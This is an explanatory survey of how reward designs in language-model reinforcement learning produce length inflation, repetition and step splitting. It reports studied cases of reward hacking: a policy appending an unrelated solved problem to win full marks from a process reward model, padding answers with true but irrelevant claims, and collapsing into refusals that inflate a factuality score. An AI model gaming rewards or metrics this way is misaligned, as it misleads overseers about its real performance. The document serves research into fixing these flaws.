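BA-DPO removed about half of the growth in answer length while still summing token rewards. SamPO instead changes the sum, sampling tokens from the longer answer so that both rewards are computed from equal numbers of tokens. This removes the direct influence of length on the rewards, but SamPO's answers were no shorter than DPO's. Both results suggest that the preference labels caused much of the growth on this dataset.

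R-DPO kept answers shortest but overcorrected for length. The trained policy's implicit reward predicted the annotators' choices less accurately when the two answers differed in length than when they did not, which suggests it had started to favour short answers. At the length-penalty strength the R-DPO paper recommends, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the policy used more Markdown formatting instead.

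In the same data, annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, but DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by a third while raising the share of formatted answers by less than the variation between runs. This suggests that the labels do not fully explain the result, since a policy that simply learned the annotators' preferences should have increased both. Summing token rewards may explain the difference, though it may also be easier for a policy to learn to write more than to change its formatting.

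### A teacher's score for every token

On-policy distillation replaces human preferences with a teacher model. The reward for each token the student generates is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.3 under the student gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and swapping the two probabilities changes the reward to −0.69.

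As with iStar's step rewards, the average score at any given point is never positive, because it equals the negative KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how far their predictions differ. If the return summed all future scores, continuing the answer would therefore lower the student's return on average, and ending it would prevent further reductions.

The usual method does not sum token rewards. In *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), each token's advantage is only its own score. The student models still padded their responses, even though a policy trained this way cannot get a larger return by writing more tokens.

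Luo and colleagues trained students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems, in three pairings with 7-billion-parameter teachers. At first, accuracy rose and repetition was rare. About half of the smaller student's training answers and a quarter of the larger one's reached the length cut-off. Then, within about 30 training steps, the share of answers that hit the cut-off rose sharply towards 100%. The share with highly repetitive endings, defined as the last 10,000 characters compressing more than tenfold, went from near zero to between 30% and 60%. Accuracy on held-out problems dropped at almost the same step. This happened in all three pairings, while the teacher and the loss formula stayed the same throughout.

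### How repetition fed on itself

Once a phrase has occurred several times, a language model gives its next occurrence a high probability, and the teacher gave it an even higher probability than the student did. If the teacher gives the next repeated word a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.90, the word receives a reward of about 0.1, whether or not it adds anything to the solution. Luo and colleagues found that repeated tokens received larger advantages than other tokens throughout training. After the collapse, their advantages were about 4 to 9 times as large on average.

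Repeated tokens hardly mattered early on because there were so few of them. If 1% of tokens are repeats and each has 4 to 9 times the advantage of other tokens, repeats make up 4% to 8% of the total advantage. After the collapse, about 30% of tokens were repeats, which would make up 63% to 79% of the total at the same ratios.

These two situations are connected because the student trains on its own answers. An update that makes repetition slightly more likely produces more repetition in the next batch of answers. The repeated text makes up more of the next update, which makes repetition more likely again. Answers that reach the cut-off contain no end token, so the student gets no direct feedback on ending them.

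The reward was local, but the student's training data depended on its earlier choices. Crediting each token separately removes the incentive to build up a total reward, but it does not remove this feedback loop.

Luo and colleagues tried two fixes together in a method called Stable-OPD. The method uses a KL penalty to keep the student close to its starting point. It also adds one complete reference solution for every four student answers to the same problem, so some of the training text always ends properly. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

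| Training | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on reference solutions | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 30.1% | 45.5% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| Stable-OPD | 36.1% | 47.6% |

With a different teacher for the small student, the KL penalty alone raised accuracy from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the reference solutions raised it to 35.7%. The team did not test the reference solutions without the penalty, so some of the larger second gain may come simply from extra supervised training on good solutions. The repairs kept repetition low, although one teacher-student pairing still drifted towards longer answers near the end.

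### Two different ways to end an answer

Yang, Yu and colleagues identified a more mundane cause in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (September 2026). Many models have more than one end token. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, typically uses a token that marks the end of a document, while a model trained for conversation typically uses one that marks the end of a message.

The team distilled a conversational Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters into a base model with 1.7 billion. At first, the student ended its answers with the document token, giving it a probability of about 0.8 there, while the teacher gave the message token a higher probability. If the teacher gives the document token a probability of 0.01 (an invented figure), the student's reward for ending correctly is log(0.01/0.8), or about −4.4. The student gave the message token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, so in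 practice it never produced that token and was never rewarded for it. Training therefore suppressed the document token, which was the student's only way of stopping.

The student's probability of producing its own end token fell to nearly zero, and its answers ran on towards the length limit. Many gave the correct solution early and then repeated themselves. The paper tests four repairs.

| Repair | What it changes | Result |
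|---|---|---|
| Accept both end tokens during generation | Only the stopping rule | Answers grew as before |
| Move the teacher's probability of ending onto the student's token | The teacher's scores | Length close to the teacher's |
| Add up the probabilities of all end tokens and treat them as one action | Both models' scores | Length close to the teacher's |
| Move the teacher's probability and forbid the student's other end tokens | The teacher's scores and the student's options | Length close to the teacher's |

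The first repair failed because the student almost never wrote the second token, and the penalty on its own token remained. The other three repairs correct the reward itself. Treating all end tokens as one action also shortened answers for pairs of Llama and Gemma models, although the Llama student's answers were still much longer than its teacher's. Both Gemma models list the same end tokens but usually end with different ones, so comparing their configuration files would not reveal the problem.

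This explanation is compatible with the feedback loop, since a student that cannot stop has plenty of room to start repeating itself. But Yang, Yu and colleagues point out that Luo's team saw the same inflation without the same mismatch in the listed end tokens. Yang and Yu's team also ran experiments with K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints, and these too suggest a further cause. The student started from the end of pretraining and already gave the teacher's end token a usable probability. It learned to use that token, but later in training it lost the ability to stop, and nearly all its answers reached the cut-off. Merging the end tokens made this late collapse more gradual but did not prevent it.

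Students that started from later K2-Horizon checkpoints stayed stable, but the team trained them for only 200 steps, compared with 400 for the pretrained student, so it could have missed a later collapse.

### The missing reason to stop

Even with the end tokens merged, answers grew for a while before shrinking again, especially in the Llama and Gemma students. Yang, Yu and colleagues trace part of this to the decision not to sum. They compared the usual update with one that charges each token for the mismatch between student and teacher in the rest of the answer. At any given point, the usual update raises the student's tendency to stop by less, and the shortfall is

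p × C,

where p is the student's probability of ending there and C is the expected mismatch still to come. If p is 0.2 and every other token leads to an expected mismatch of 2, then C is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the shortfall is 0.32. It is never negative, and it shrinks to zero as the student comes to match the teacher.

Ending an answer avoids all later mismatch, but the usual update credits each token only with its own score, so it leaves out this reason to stop. The update may still encourage stopping if the teacher strongly favours ending there. All the team's training runs used per-token credit, so the proof doesn't establish how much of the growth a summed return would have prevented.

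A teacher can also discourage a student from stopping because the teacher itself would have kept writing. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, while most students' training answers were limited to 32,000. Under direct distillation, answers quickly grew longer, were often cut off and became repetitive. One student solved a competition problem and then repeated the same check of its answer 972 times.

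He et al. first removed the teacher's scores from the tokens that end the reasoning or the message. This helped for a time, but cut-offs rose sharply later in training, so direct penalties on the end token were only part of the problem. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the student's starting policy then reduced cut-offs to nearly zero while accuracy kept improving. The same kind of penalty, used on its own, helped much less in Luo et al., where the models, data and settings were different. Other teams score only the early part of each answer, before the student drifts into text where the teacher's scores are unreliable.

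A student model's answers can get longer without the model becoming less capable. In the Qwen3 experiments of Yang, Yu and colleagues, accuracy often still improved despite severe length inflation when grading was based on a boxed answer. Answers that ran on scored lower when grading used only the last 300 characters. Part of a measured fall in accuracy can therefore come from answers that never finish, even if the student can still solve the problems.

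An outcome reward can penalise an answer that never reaches a conclusion, but Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* that adding it to the teacher's signal with fixed weights can itself make training collapse. The outcome reward pushes every token of an answer in the same direction, while the teacher's signal differs from token to token, and the two conflicted at about 40% of positions. In some tasks the outcome reward's gradient was also thousands of times larger than the teacher's. Training stayed stable when the team brought the two signals to a similar size and used the teacher's only where it did not oppose the outcome reward.

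## Averaged step rewards: easy filler, split steps and merged steps

Dividing the summed step scores by the number of steps removes the reward for length alone. But a policy that sets its own step boundaries also controls the denominator. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained one model under four reward designs built on the same PRM. Under two designs the step count climbed throughout training, and under a third it collapsed to one, until the team added safeguards.

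### Four rewards from one scorer

The PRM in these experiments is a 14-billion-parameter language model. It writes a short rationale for each step of a solution, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes or no on the whole solution. The team trained it without reference answers. Instead, they had a larger model check each training solution 16 times and set each step's label by majority vote. These labels matched the team's own on 89% of the 788 steps they marked by hand.

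The team first taught the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to enclose each step in a pair of tags, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 maths problems, with 16 answers per problem. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Design | What the policy receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Process-Aware | 1 if the final verdict is yes, otherwise 0 | 41.13% |
| Step-Augmented | 0.4 × the share of steps marked correct + 0.6 × the verdict | Lowest of the four |
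| Selective Advantage | The Process-Aware advantage, set to 0 on steps whose mark conflicts with it | 44.0% |
| Global Step-Reward | 0.8 × the Process-Aware advantage + 0.2 × an advantage computed from the step marks | 41.19% |

Training on the true answers reached 38% on the same average, and rewarding the policy by coin flip left it at its starting level of 29.67%. Selective Advantage's lead of about 3 points is uncertain because each AIME set has only 30 problems. If the three tests count equally, that lead equals fewer than three problems on one AIME set.

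Selective Advantage and Global Step-Reward also needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without it the policy exploited both. Rahman and colleagues do not give the penalty's formula, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy depends on it.

### From 19 steps to 39

Only the Step-Augmented design averages the step marks directly. During training, its reward and the mean number of steps rose together. One problem was to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17_b divides 97_b. The policy solved it in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270. Converting the two numbers to base 10 went from two steps to nine, one of which reads "This simplifies to b + 7". Both solutions reach the right answer, 70.

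Splitting steps raises the share of correct steps only if the PRM marks at least one step wrong. If every step is marked correct, the share is 1 regardless of the number of steps. With one error in 5 steps the share is 0.80, and with one error in 15 it is 0.93. The policy writes its solution before the PRM marks anything, so a habit of writing small steps raises the share when there is an error and leaves it unchanged otherwise. That may be why the policy also split steps in a correct solution, where doing so had little benefit.

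At a weight of 0.4, raising the average step score from 0.80 to 0.93 adds only about 0.05 to the reward, while a favourable verdict adds 0.6. But GRPO can magnify this small difference. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem get a negative verdict and each contains one marked error. Eight answers have 5 steps and earn 0.32, and the other eight have 15 steps and earn about 0.37. GRPO's normalisation then gives the long answers an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. The verdict alone would produce the same gap in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. When all the verdicts agree, the step scores alone determine the update, as in Ma and colleagues' all-failure groups.

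The effect of splitting also depends on which steps the policy splits. Some PRMs mark every step after a mistake as wrong. If a five-step solution has its mistake in step four, the share of steps marked correct is 3/5, or 0.60. Splitting each of the three correct steps into three raises the share to 9/11, or 0.82. Splitting the last step would lower it.

Selective Advantage does not average step marks, but without the penalty its step count grew even more. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the PRM, which struggled with long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so the selection had almost nothing to act on. Selective Advantage also gives a step marked correct a positive advantage in a successful answer and zero advantage in a failed one, so the update can reinforce easy steps that the PRM marks correct but never directly discourages them. If a failed answer has 20 steps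 and the PRM marks one of them wrong, the other 19 get zero advantage.

The same weakness can appear wherever the policy labels its own steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) has the policy number its steps and rewards the sound opening of a solution. It lists splitting into micro-steps as a limitation, because splitting lets the policy increase the amount of text that earns reward. Shortening the rewarded opening reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which trained policies either inserted many correct but unnecessary steps or wrote very few steps, without becoming more accurate.

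### Appending a problem already solved

The most damaging exploit in the *ScalePRM* experiments did not depend on step rewards. It appeared in early runs, which rewarded the PRM's verdict without checking the format of the response. The policy attempted the assigned problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave full marks.

In one case where the right answer was 204, the policy appended an exercise on multiplying a matrix by −1/2, solved it, repeated it, and earned a reward of 1. With scorers that checked each step, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to near zero. A scorer that gave only a verdict, without marking individual steps, seemed to work until about update 400 and then failed suddenly.

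The reward was a single verdict, so the flaw here was in the scorer. The team responded by giving no reward unless the response contained exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Averaging the step marks would have allowed the same exploit, because correct steps from another problem offset an error in the average as well as any other filler does.

### Why one step beat four

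Global Step-Reward had the opposite effect, and without the penalty the policy learned to put its entire solution inside one pair of step tags. The PRM still looked for several steps inside the tags, but it typically marked the first one correct, and that mark counted for the whole solution. Under the minimum rule, Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions shrink to one step.

The design comes from *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a solver and a verifier together. In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K if the verifier marks it correct and −1/K if incorrect. The stated purpose of dividing by K is to remove any bias towards a particular number of steps, so the solver can choose a suitable number for each problem.

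The preference for one-step solutions comes from the baseline, though Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse to the division, since a one-step solution gets a reward of 1 while each step of a longer one gets a fraction. Four correct steps at 0.25 also total 1, so division alone favors neither solution. The baseline is the mean of the step rewards pooled across all answers to a problem. The method subtracts this mean from every step reward, divides by the standard deviation of the pooled rewards, and credits each token with the sum from its own step onward.

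For example, suppose the pool holds one correct answer with a single step and another with four steps. The paper's formula gives step rewards of 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.4.

| Correct answer | Reward per step | Total reward | Total after subtracting 0.4 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 |
| Four steps | 0.25 | 1 | 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 |

The four-step answer has the baseline subtracted four times. The standard deviation is 0.3, so the opening tokens of the two answers get step advantages of +2 and −2, although the answers are equally good. Both answers have the same verdict, so the verdict doesn't distinguish them.

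After subtraction, an answer with K steps and total reward T is left with T − Kμ, where μ is the pooled mean. At the same total, each extra step lowers this amount by μ when μ is positive and raises it when μ is negative, as happens when most steps in the pool are marked wrong. If the two answers above were wrong, with one step at −1 and four steps at −0.25 each, the single-step answer would get −0.6 and the four-step answer +0.6. The formula therefore rewards merging steps on problems the policy mostly solves and splitting them on problems it mostly fails. For a PRM that marks most steps correct, this predicts the collapse to one step. Subtracting the mean total from each answer's total instead would give both correct answers zero.

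*RL Tango* does not report such a collapse. With GRPO, it raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 37.0% to 46.1%, starting from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A likely reason for the lack of collapse is that the weight on the step advantages began at 0.1 and shrank towards 0.001, explicitly to limit reward hacking late in training, whereas Rahman's team kept it at 0.2. The verifier also kept learning from true answers. In a small test on joining the last letters of words, a solver trained with a frozen verifier was less accurate than one trained on outcome rewards alone.

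### Averages over an endless run

Subtracting an average reward from every step is standard practice in one branch of classic reinforcement learning. In the average-reward setting, as *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes it, experience runs on without episodes and the agent maximises its reward per step, called the reward rate. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the rate r̄ as the limit, as n grows, of

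(1/n) × (expected R₁ + expected R₂ + … + expected Rₙ),

where R is the reward at each step. The return then adds up each reward's difference from the rate:

(R₁ − r̄) + (R₂ − r̄) + (R₃ − r̄) + …

An activity is worth continuing only while it yields more than r̄, because the agent could spend that time elsewhere. For example, suppose a berry picker gets 10 berries from a fresh bush in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the following minutes, and the walk to the next bush takes two minutes.

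| Minutes at each bush | Berries per bush | Minutes including the walk | Berries per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 30 | 7 | 4.3 |

The picker does best by leaving after three minutes. The third minute yields 6 berries, more than the long-run rate of 4.8, and the fourth yields only 4.

Averaging within one episode favors a different stopping point than averaging over the long run. If a single visit is the whole episode and the score is the mean yield per minute at the bush, the picker scores highest by leaving after one minute, with a mean of 10 berries per minute and 20 berries still on the bush. The mean rewards leaving early even though the time saved has no use, since nothing happens after the episode. The threshold for continuing also varies between answers, because a new step only has to beat the mean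 of the answer it belongs to, whereas a long-run average holds every activity to the same rate.

Global Step-Reward subtracts μ for each step the model writes, which follows the average-reward pattern but doesn't fit this setting. A berry picker who leaves a bush goes on to pick berries at the average rate from other bushes, but a language model that finishes an answer one step sooner gets no further reward from the step it saved.

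An agent in the average-reward setting must estimate its average reward rate as it learns. R-learning, which Schwartz introduced in 1993, updates the estimated value of each action using the reward minus the current rate estimate. According to *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026), it updates the rate estimate only after the agent chooses an action for its high estimated value, not after exploratory actions.

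In semi-Markov problems, actions take different lengths of time, and the reward rate is measured per unit of time rather than per decision. Splitting a three-minute visit into three one-minute decisions then leaves the rate unchanged, because the total berries and minutes stay the same. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, proved that a learning method for such problems converges under a broader range of ways to estimate the best achievable rate. Li and colleagues' segments of about 350 tokens similarly remove the reward for splitting a solution.

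### Leaving out the doubtful part

A mean can also reward a policy for leaving out steps. *FAPO* (2025) describes an experiment in which a policy's reward was the proportion of correct steps before the first detected error. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, it earns 0.6. Leaving out the doubtful step might earn the full 1 if the scorer does not mark the gap as an error. The policy improved on the baseline at first but then stalled. It had learned to write only the steps it was very confident about and skip the rest, which made its reasoning less reliable.

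There is more evidence from factual writing, where evaluators commonly divide an answer into separate claims and check each against search results. Factual precision is the share of claims that are true, which is an average with each true claim scored 1 and each false claim scored 0. One safe sentence about a person can score 100%, while a full biography with 45 true claims and 5 false ones scores 90%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that optimising for factuality alone taught models to write much shorter and less detailed answers.

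Imitating precise answers had the same effect. The team had a model write ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, kept the most precise answer to each, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the selection. Average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of true claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The answers also came with a new reasoning format, which may have contributed to the drop. When the team then used DPO, it paired only answers of similar length, because the more precise answer tends to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to shorten its answers.

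### BLEU's early remedy

Machine translation faced this problem two decades earlier. BLEU, a metric that IBM researchers devised in 2001, measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in human reference translations. This is another form of precision, and a translation consisting of one safe word could score perfectly on single words. BLEU therefore multiplies the score by a brevity penalty when the output's length c is less than the reference length r:

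exp(1 − r/c).

BLEU multiplies the score of a ten-word translation by exp(−1), or 0.37, when the reference has twenty words. Translations longer than the reference get no bonus or penalty for length, since their extra words already lower precision. BLEU also limits how often a repeated word can count, which prevents the kind of repetition that raised the score given by Wang and colleagues' critic. METEOR, a later metric, combines precision with recall and gives recall more weight.

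Both repairs need a reference that shows how much an answer should contain. For an open question such as a request for a biography, nobody has a complete list of relevant facts. One substitute sets a target of K true claims and defines recall as

min(1, S/K),

where S is the number of true claims in the answer. The reward is then F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 20, one true claim on its own has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, and F1 is about 0.10. An answer with 16 true claims out of 20 scores 0.80. The weakness is K itself, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider semi-arbitrary. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question in advance, and adds a length penalty to discourage the opposite fault of rambling.

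### Paying for detail brings back filler

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose a reward with three terms:

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ are weights. The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The table shows what the policy learned as the team varied the weights. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model to the original.

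| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In the second row, the policy trained with only the precision term made more true claims than the original model, although we would expect fewer. The 1 added to the denominator can explain part of this. On average, a new claim raises plain precision only if its chance of being true exceeds S/T, but it raises the smoothed version if that chance exceeds S/(T + 1). For an answer with a single true claim, the first threshold is 1, so no further claim can raise the score. The second is 0.5, so adding any claim that is more likely true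 than false raises the score on average. The smoothed term also always gives longer answers a slightly higher reward at the same precision, with ten true claims scoring 0.91 and fifty scoring 0.98.

An averaged factuality reward credits any true claim, relevant or not. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, noted that few details were available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Each safe fact diluted any errors in the answer. Adding a reward term for detail without one for relevance improved the answers' scores on both measures of factuality, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. The additional true claims were general statements with less bearing on the question.

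The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but slightly lowered precision. With a detail weight ten times larger, the policy made 88% more true claims than the original model, but the judge again preferred the original's answers more often. The larger weight also encourages riskier claims. For an answer with 9 true claims out of 10, a new claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being true is above about 0.73, compared with 0.82 under the smaller weight.

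*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the detail and relevance terms as protection against overly short answers and compares them with a binary reward that penalises any factual inconsistency. Safe filler cannot dilute an error under the binary reward. But each additional claim is another chance to lose the whole reward, so the binary reward alone still gives the policy a reason to say little.

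### An independent rerun

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five published methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Their rerun of Chen and Kulikov's method used about a tenth of the original training. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual instructions, while the average number of true claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 and from 20.0 to 18.1, respectively. The policy produced slightly less content, even though the formula slightly rewards producing more. But the training reward stayed flat, so these small changes may not be a response to the incentive. Such a short run also cannot show what the full method would do.

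The rerun gives stronger evidence of irrelevant filler. Amatya and colleagues found claims that were supported by the evidence but irrelevant to the prompt in 36% of the biographies from this method. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers, so true but irrelevant claims had raised those methods' apparent accuracy.

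Refusing to answer can also raise an average if the average covers only the questions a model attempts. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 for a correct short answer, 1 for openly declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A policy with probability p of being right earns 2p − (1 − p) on average by attempting a question. This exceeds 1 only if p is above two thirds, so the policy earns more by declining hard questions. Every run by Amatya and colleagues that used the released learning rate or skipped the initial supervised stage collapsed into refusals.

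The released KnowRL model declined most questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The published measure leaves refusals out of the denominator. On that measure, the score rose from 2.00 to 5.71 in the rerun. Amatya's team attributes the gain to the excluded refusals.

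## Averaging the training loss over tokens: a hidden length incentive

Even with a single outcome reward, the algorithm computes thousands of token losses and averages them into one number. The averaging method doesn't change the rewards, but it determines how strongly the update discourages a long wrong answer compared with a short one.

### From one reward to thousands of token losses

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which several experiments in earlier sections also used. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 as a form of PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second model to estimate the baseline, whereas GRPO calculates it from the rewards of a group of answers to the same question. One update works as follows.

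1. The policy writes a group of G answers to one question, for example 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
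4. Every token receives the advantage of its answer.
5. For each token, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. As in PPO, a limit on this ratio, often 20% either way, keeps each update small.
6. The algorithm averages the results over tokens and changes the policy to raise that average. The loss is the same average with a minus sign.

Length plays no part until step 6. Let Lᵢ be the sum of the token terms in answer i, and Tᵢ its number of tokens. Three averaging rules are in use:

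- per-answer average: (L₁/T₁ + … + L_G/T_G) / G
- token average: (L₁ + … + L_G) / (T₁ + … + T_G)
- fixed length: (L₁/M + … + L_G/M) / G, where M is a constant such as the token limit.

Standard GRPO uses the per-answer average. According to *ARLArena* (2026), a study of training methods for agents, the per-answer and token averages are the two most common rules in practice.

All three rules divide an answer's sum by some length and then average over answers. The token average is the same as dividing every answer's sum by the group's mean length. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. The table shows what each of their tokens receives, before dividing by G, if the mean length is 550 and M is 2,000.

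| Rule | Divisor | Token in the 100-token answer | Token in the 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-answer average | The answer's own length | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Token average | Mean length, 550 | −0.0018 | −0.0018 |
| Fixed length | Constant, 2,000 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

Under the per-answer average, training discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one. Right answers have a positive advantage. If it is 1, each token of the short answer gets a weight of 0.01 and each token of the long one gets 0.001, so training favours short right answers.

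The incentive becomes clearer if the division moves into the reward. With b as the baseline, and leaving aside the limit on the ratio, the per-answer average produces the update that a textbook algorithm would make if an answer's reward were

(r − b) / T.

A wrong answer has a negative numerator, so it is worth more the longer it is, while a longer right answer is worth less. The effect resembles padding, but lengthening a wrong answer isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because its measured reward is 0 at any length.

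Under the fixed-length rule, the long wrong answer in the table receives −0.5 in total and the short one −0.05, because the long answer contains ten times as many choices. The totals differ by the same ratio under the textbook method, which gives each choice the full advantage. Averaged over many samples, the textbook update follows the reward alone and does not favor short answers over long ones.

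Software can change the averaging rule unintentionally. Lambert warns that the balance between short and long answers can flip when a program adds up gradients over several small batches before each update. In the extreme case, where each small batch holds a single answer, averaging over the tokens in each batch gives the per-answer average.

### Wrong answers that kept growing

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first having it imitate worked solutions, and its answers grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that its reasoning was developing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the per-answer average could have caused part of the growth.

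"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides each answer's summed token loss by a fixed length instead of the answer's own length. Both methods were used to train the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with a reward of 1 or 0. Under both, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept getting longer and Dr. GRPO's did not. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about the same. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters and extra maths pretraining showed a similar difference in length.

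The comparison doesn't isolate the averaging rule, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation in step 3. That division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or almost never solves. A question with 1 right answer in 16 has a standard deviation of 0.24, and one with 8 has 0.5, so the division scales up the first question's advantages about twice as much. Very hard questions tend to draw long wrong answers, so dropping the division could also have affected length.

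The problem is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's published formula does not. They suspect the habit carried over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of the same size, so dividing by its length is harmless.

*R²PO* (2026) reports answer lengths early in training on the first 100 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Over 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212. The increase fits the theory, but it is only 5% and is based only on those of the 100 problems that the model got wrong. Wrong answers were also a third longer than right ones before any training. Hard problems take more writing and produce more mistakes, so a gap in length is not by itself evidence of a biased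 loss.

The effect on right answers can matter more when a complete answer has to be long. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, and the per-answer average also gave their tokens larger gradients. The paper argues that this pushes the policy towards reporting fewer objects, a form of truncation, and uses the fixed-length rule to avoid it.

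### The case for counting every token equally

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported the same weakness after training a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, to write long solutions. They argued that the per-answer average gives each token in a long answer too little weight, so the policy learns too little from good long answers and is not discouraged enough from writing bad ones, which in their runs often contained gibberish and repetition. Answers grew longer, and the policy's choices became more random. To address this, they switched to the token average.

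They added it as one of several changes and tested the model on the 2024 AIME after each. Every figure is an average over 32 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers that hit the length cut-off | 36% |
| + looser upper limit on the probability ratio | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41% |
| + token average | 42% |
| + replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

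The token average contributed 1 of the 20 points, or about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test. Yu and colleagues say it improved accuracy less than the other changes did, and recommend it for steadier training and healthier growth in length. The changes were added cumulatively, so the table doesn't show what effect the token average would have had without the two earlier measures against overlong answers, which may already have removed much of the problem.

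The argument about long answers is stronger when a task calls for answers of very different lengths. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each answer by choosing between almost no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning. They used the token average because the per-answer average would have given weaker gradients to the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. Training shortened the model's average answer on MATH-500 from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. They did not train a version with the per-answer average, so their results don't show that the averaging rule caused the saving.

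### When right and wrong answers differ in length

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the per-answer average gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. The token average instead gives more weight to whichever side has the longer answers. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this side effect sign-length coupling.

In the group with 4 right and 12 wrong answers, if the right ones have 500 tokens each and the wrong ones 1,000, the right answers' total weight is 4 × 500 × 1.73, or about 3,460. The wrong answers' total is 12 × 1,000 × 0.577, or about 6,920. The update therefore puts twice as much weight on discouraging wrong answers as on encouraging right ones.

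Whether this counts as a bias depends on the definition. The fixed-length rule produces the same two-to-one ratio, and Liu and colleagues call that rule unbiased because its average update points in the direction that raises expected reward. The imbalance doesn't change that direction, but it can make individual updates noisier, which might make training less stable.

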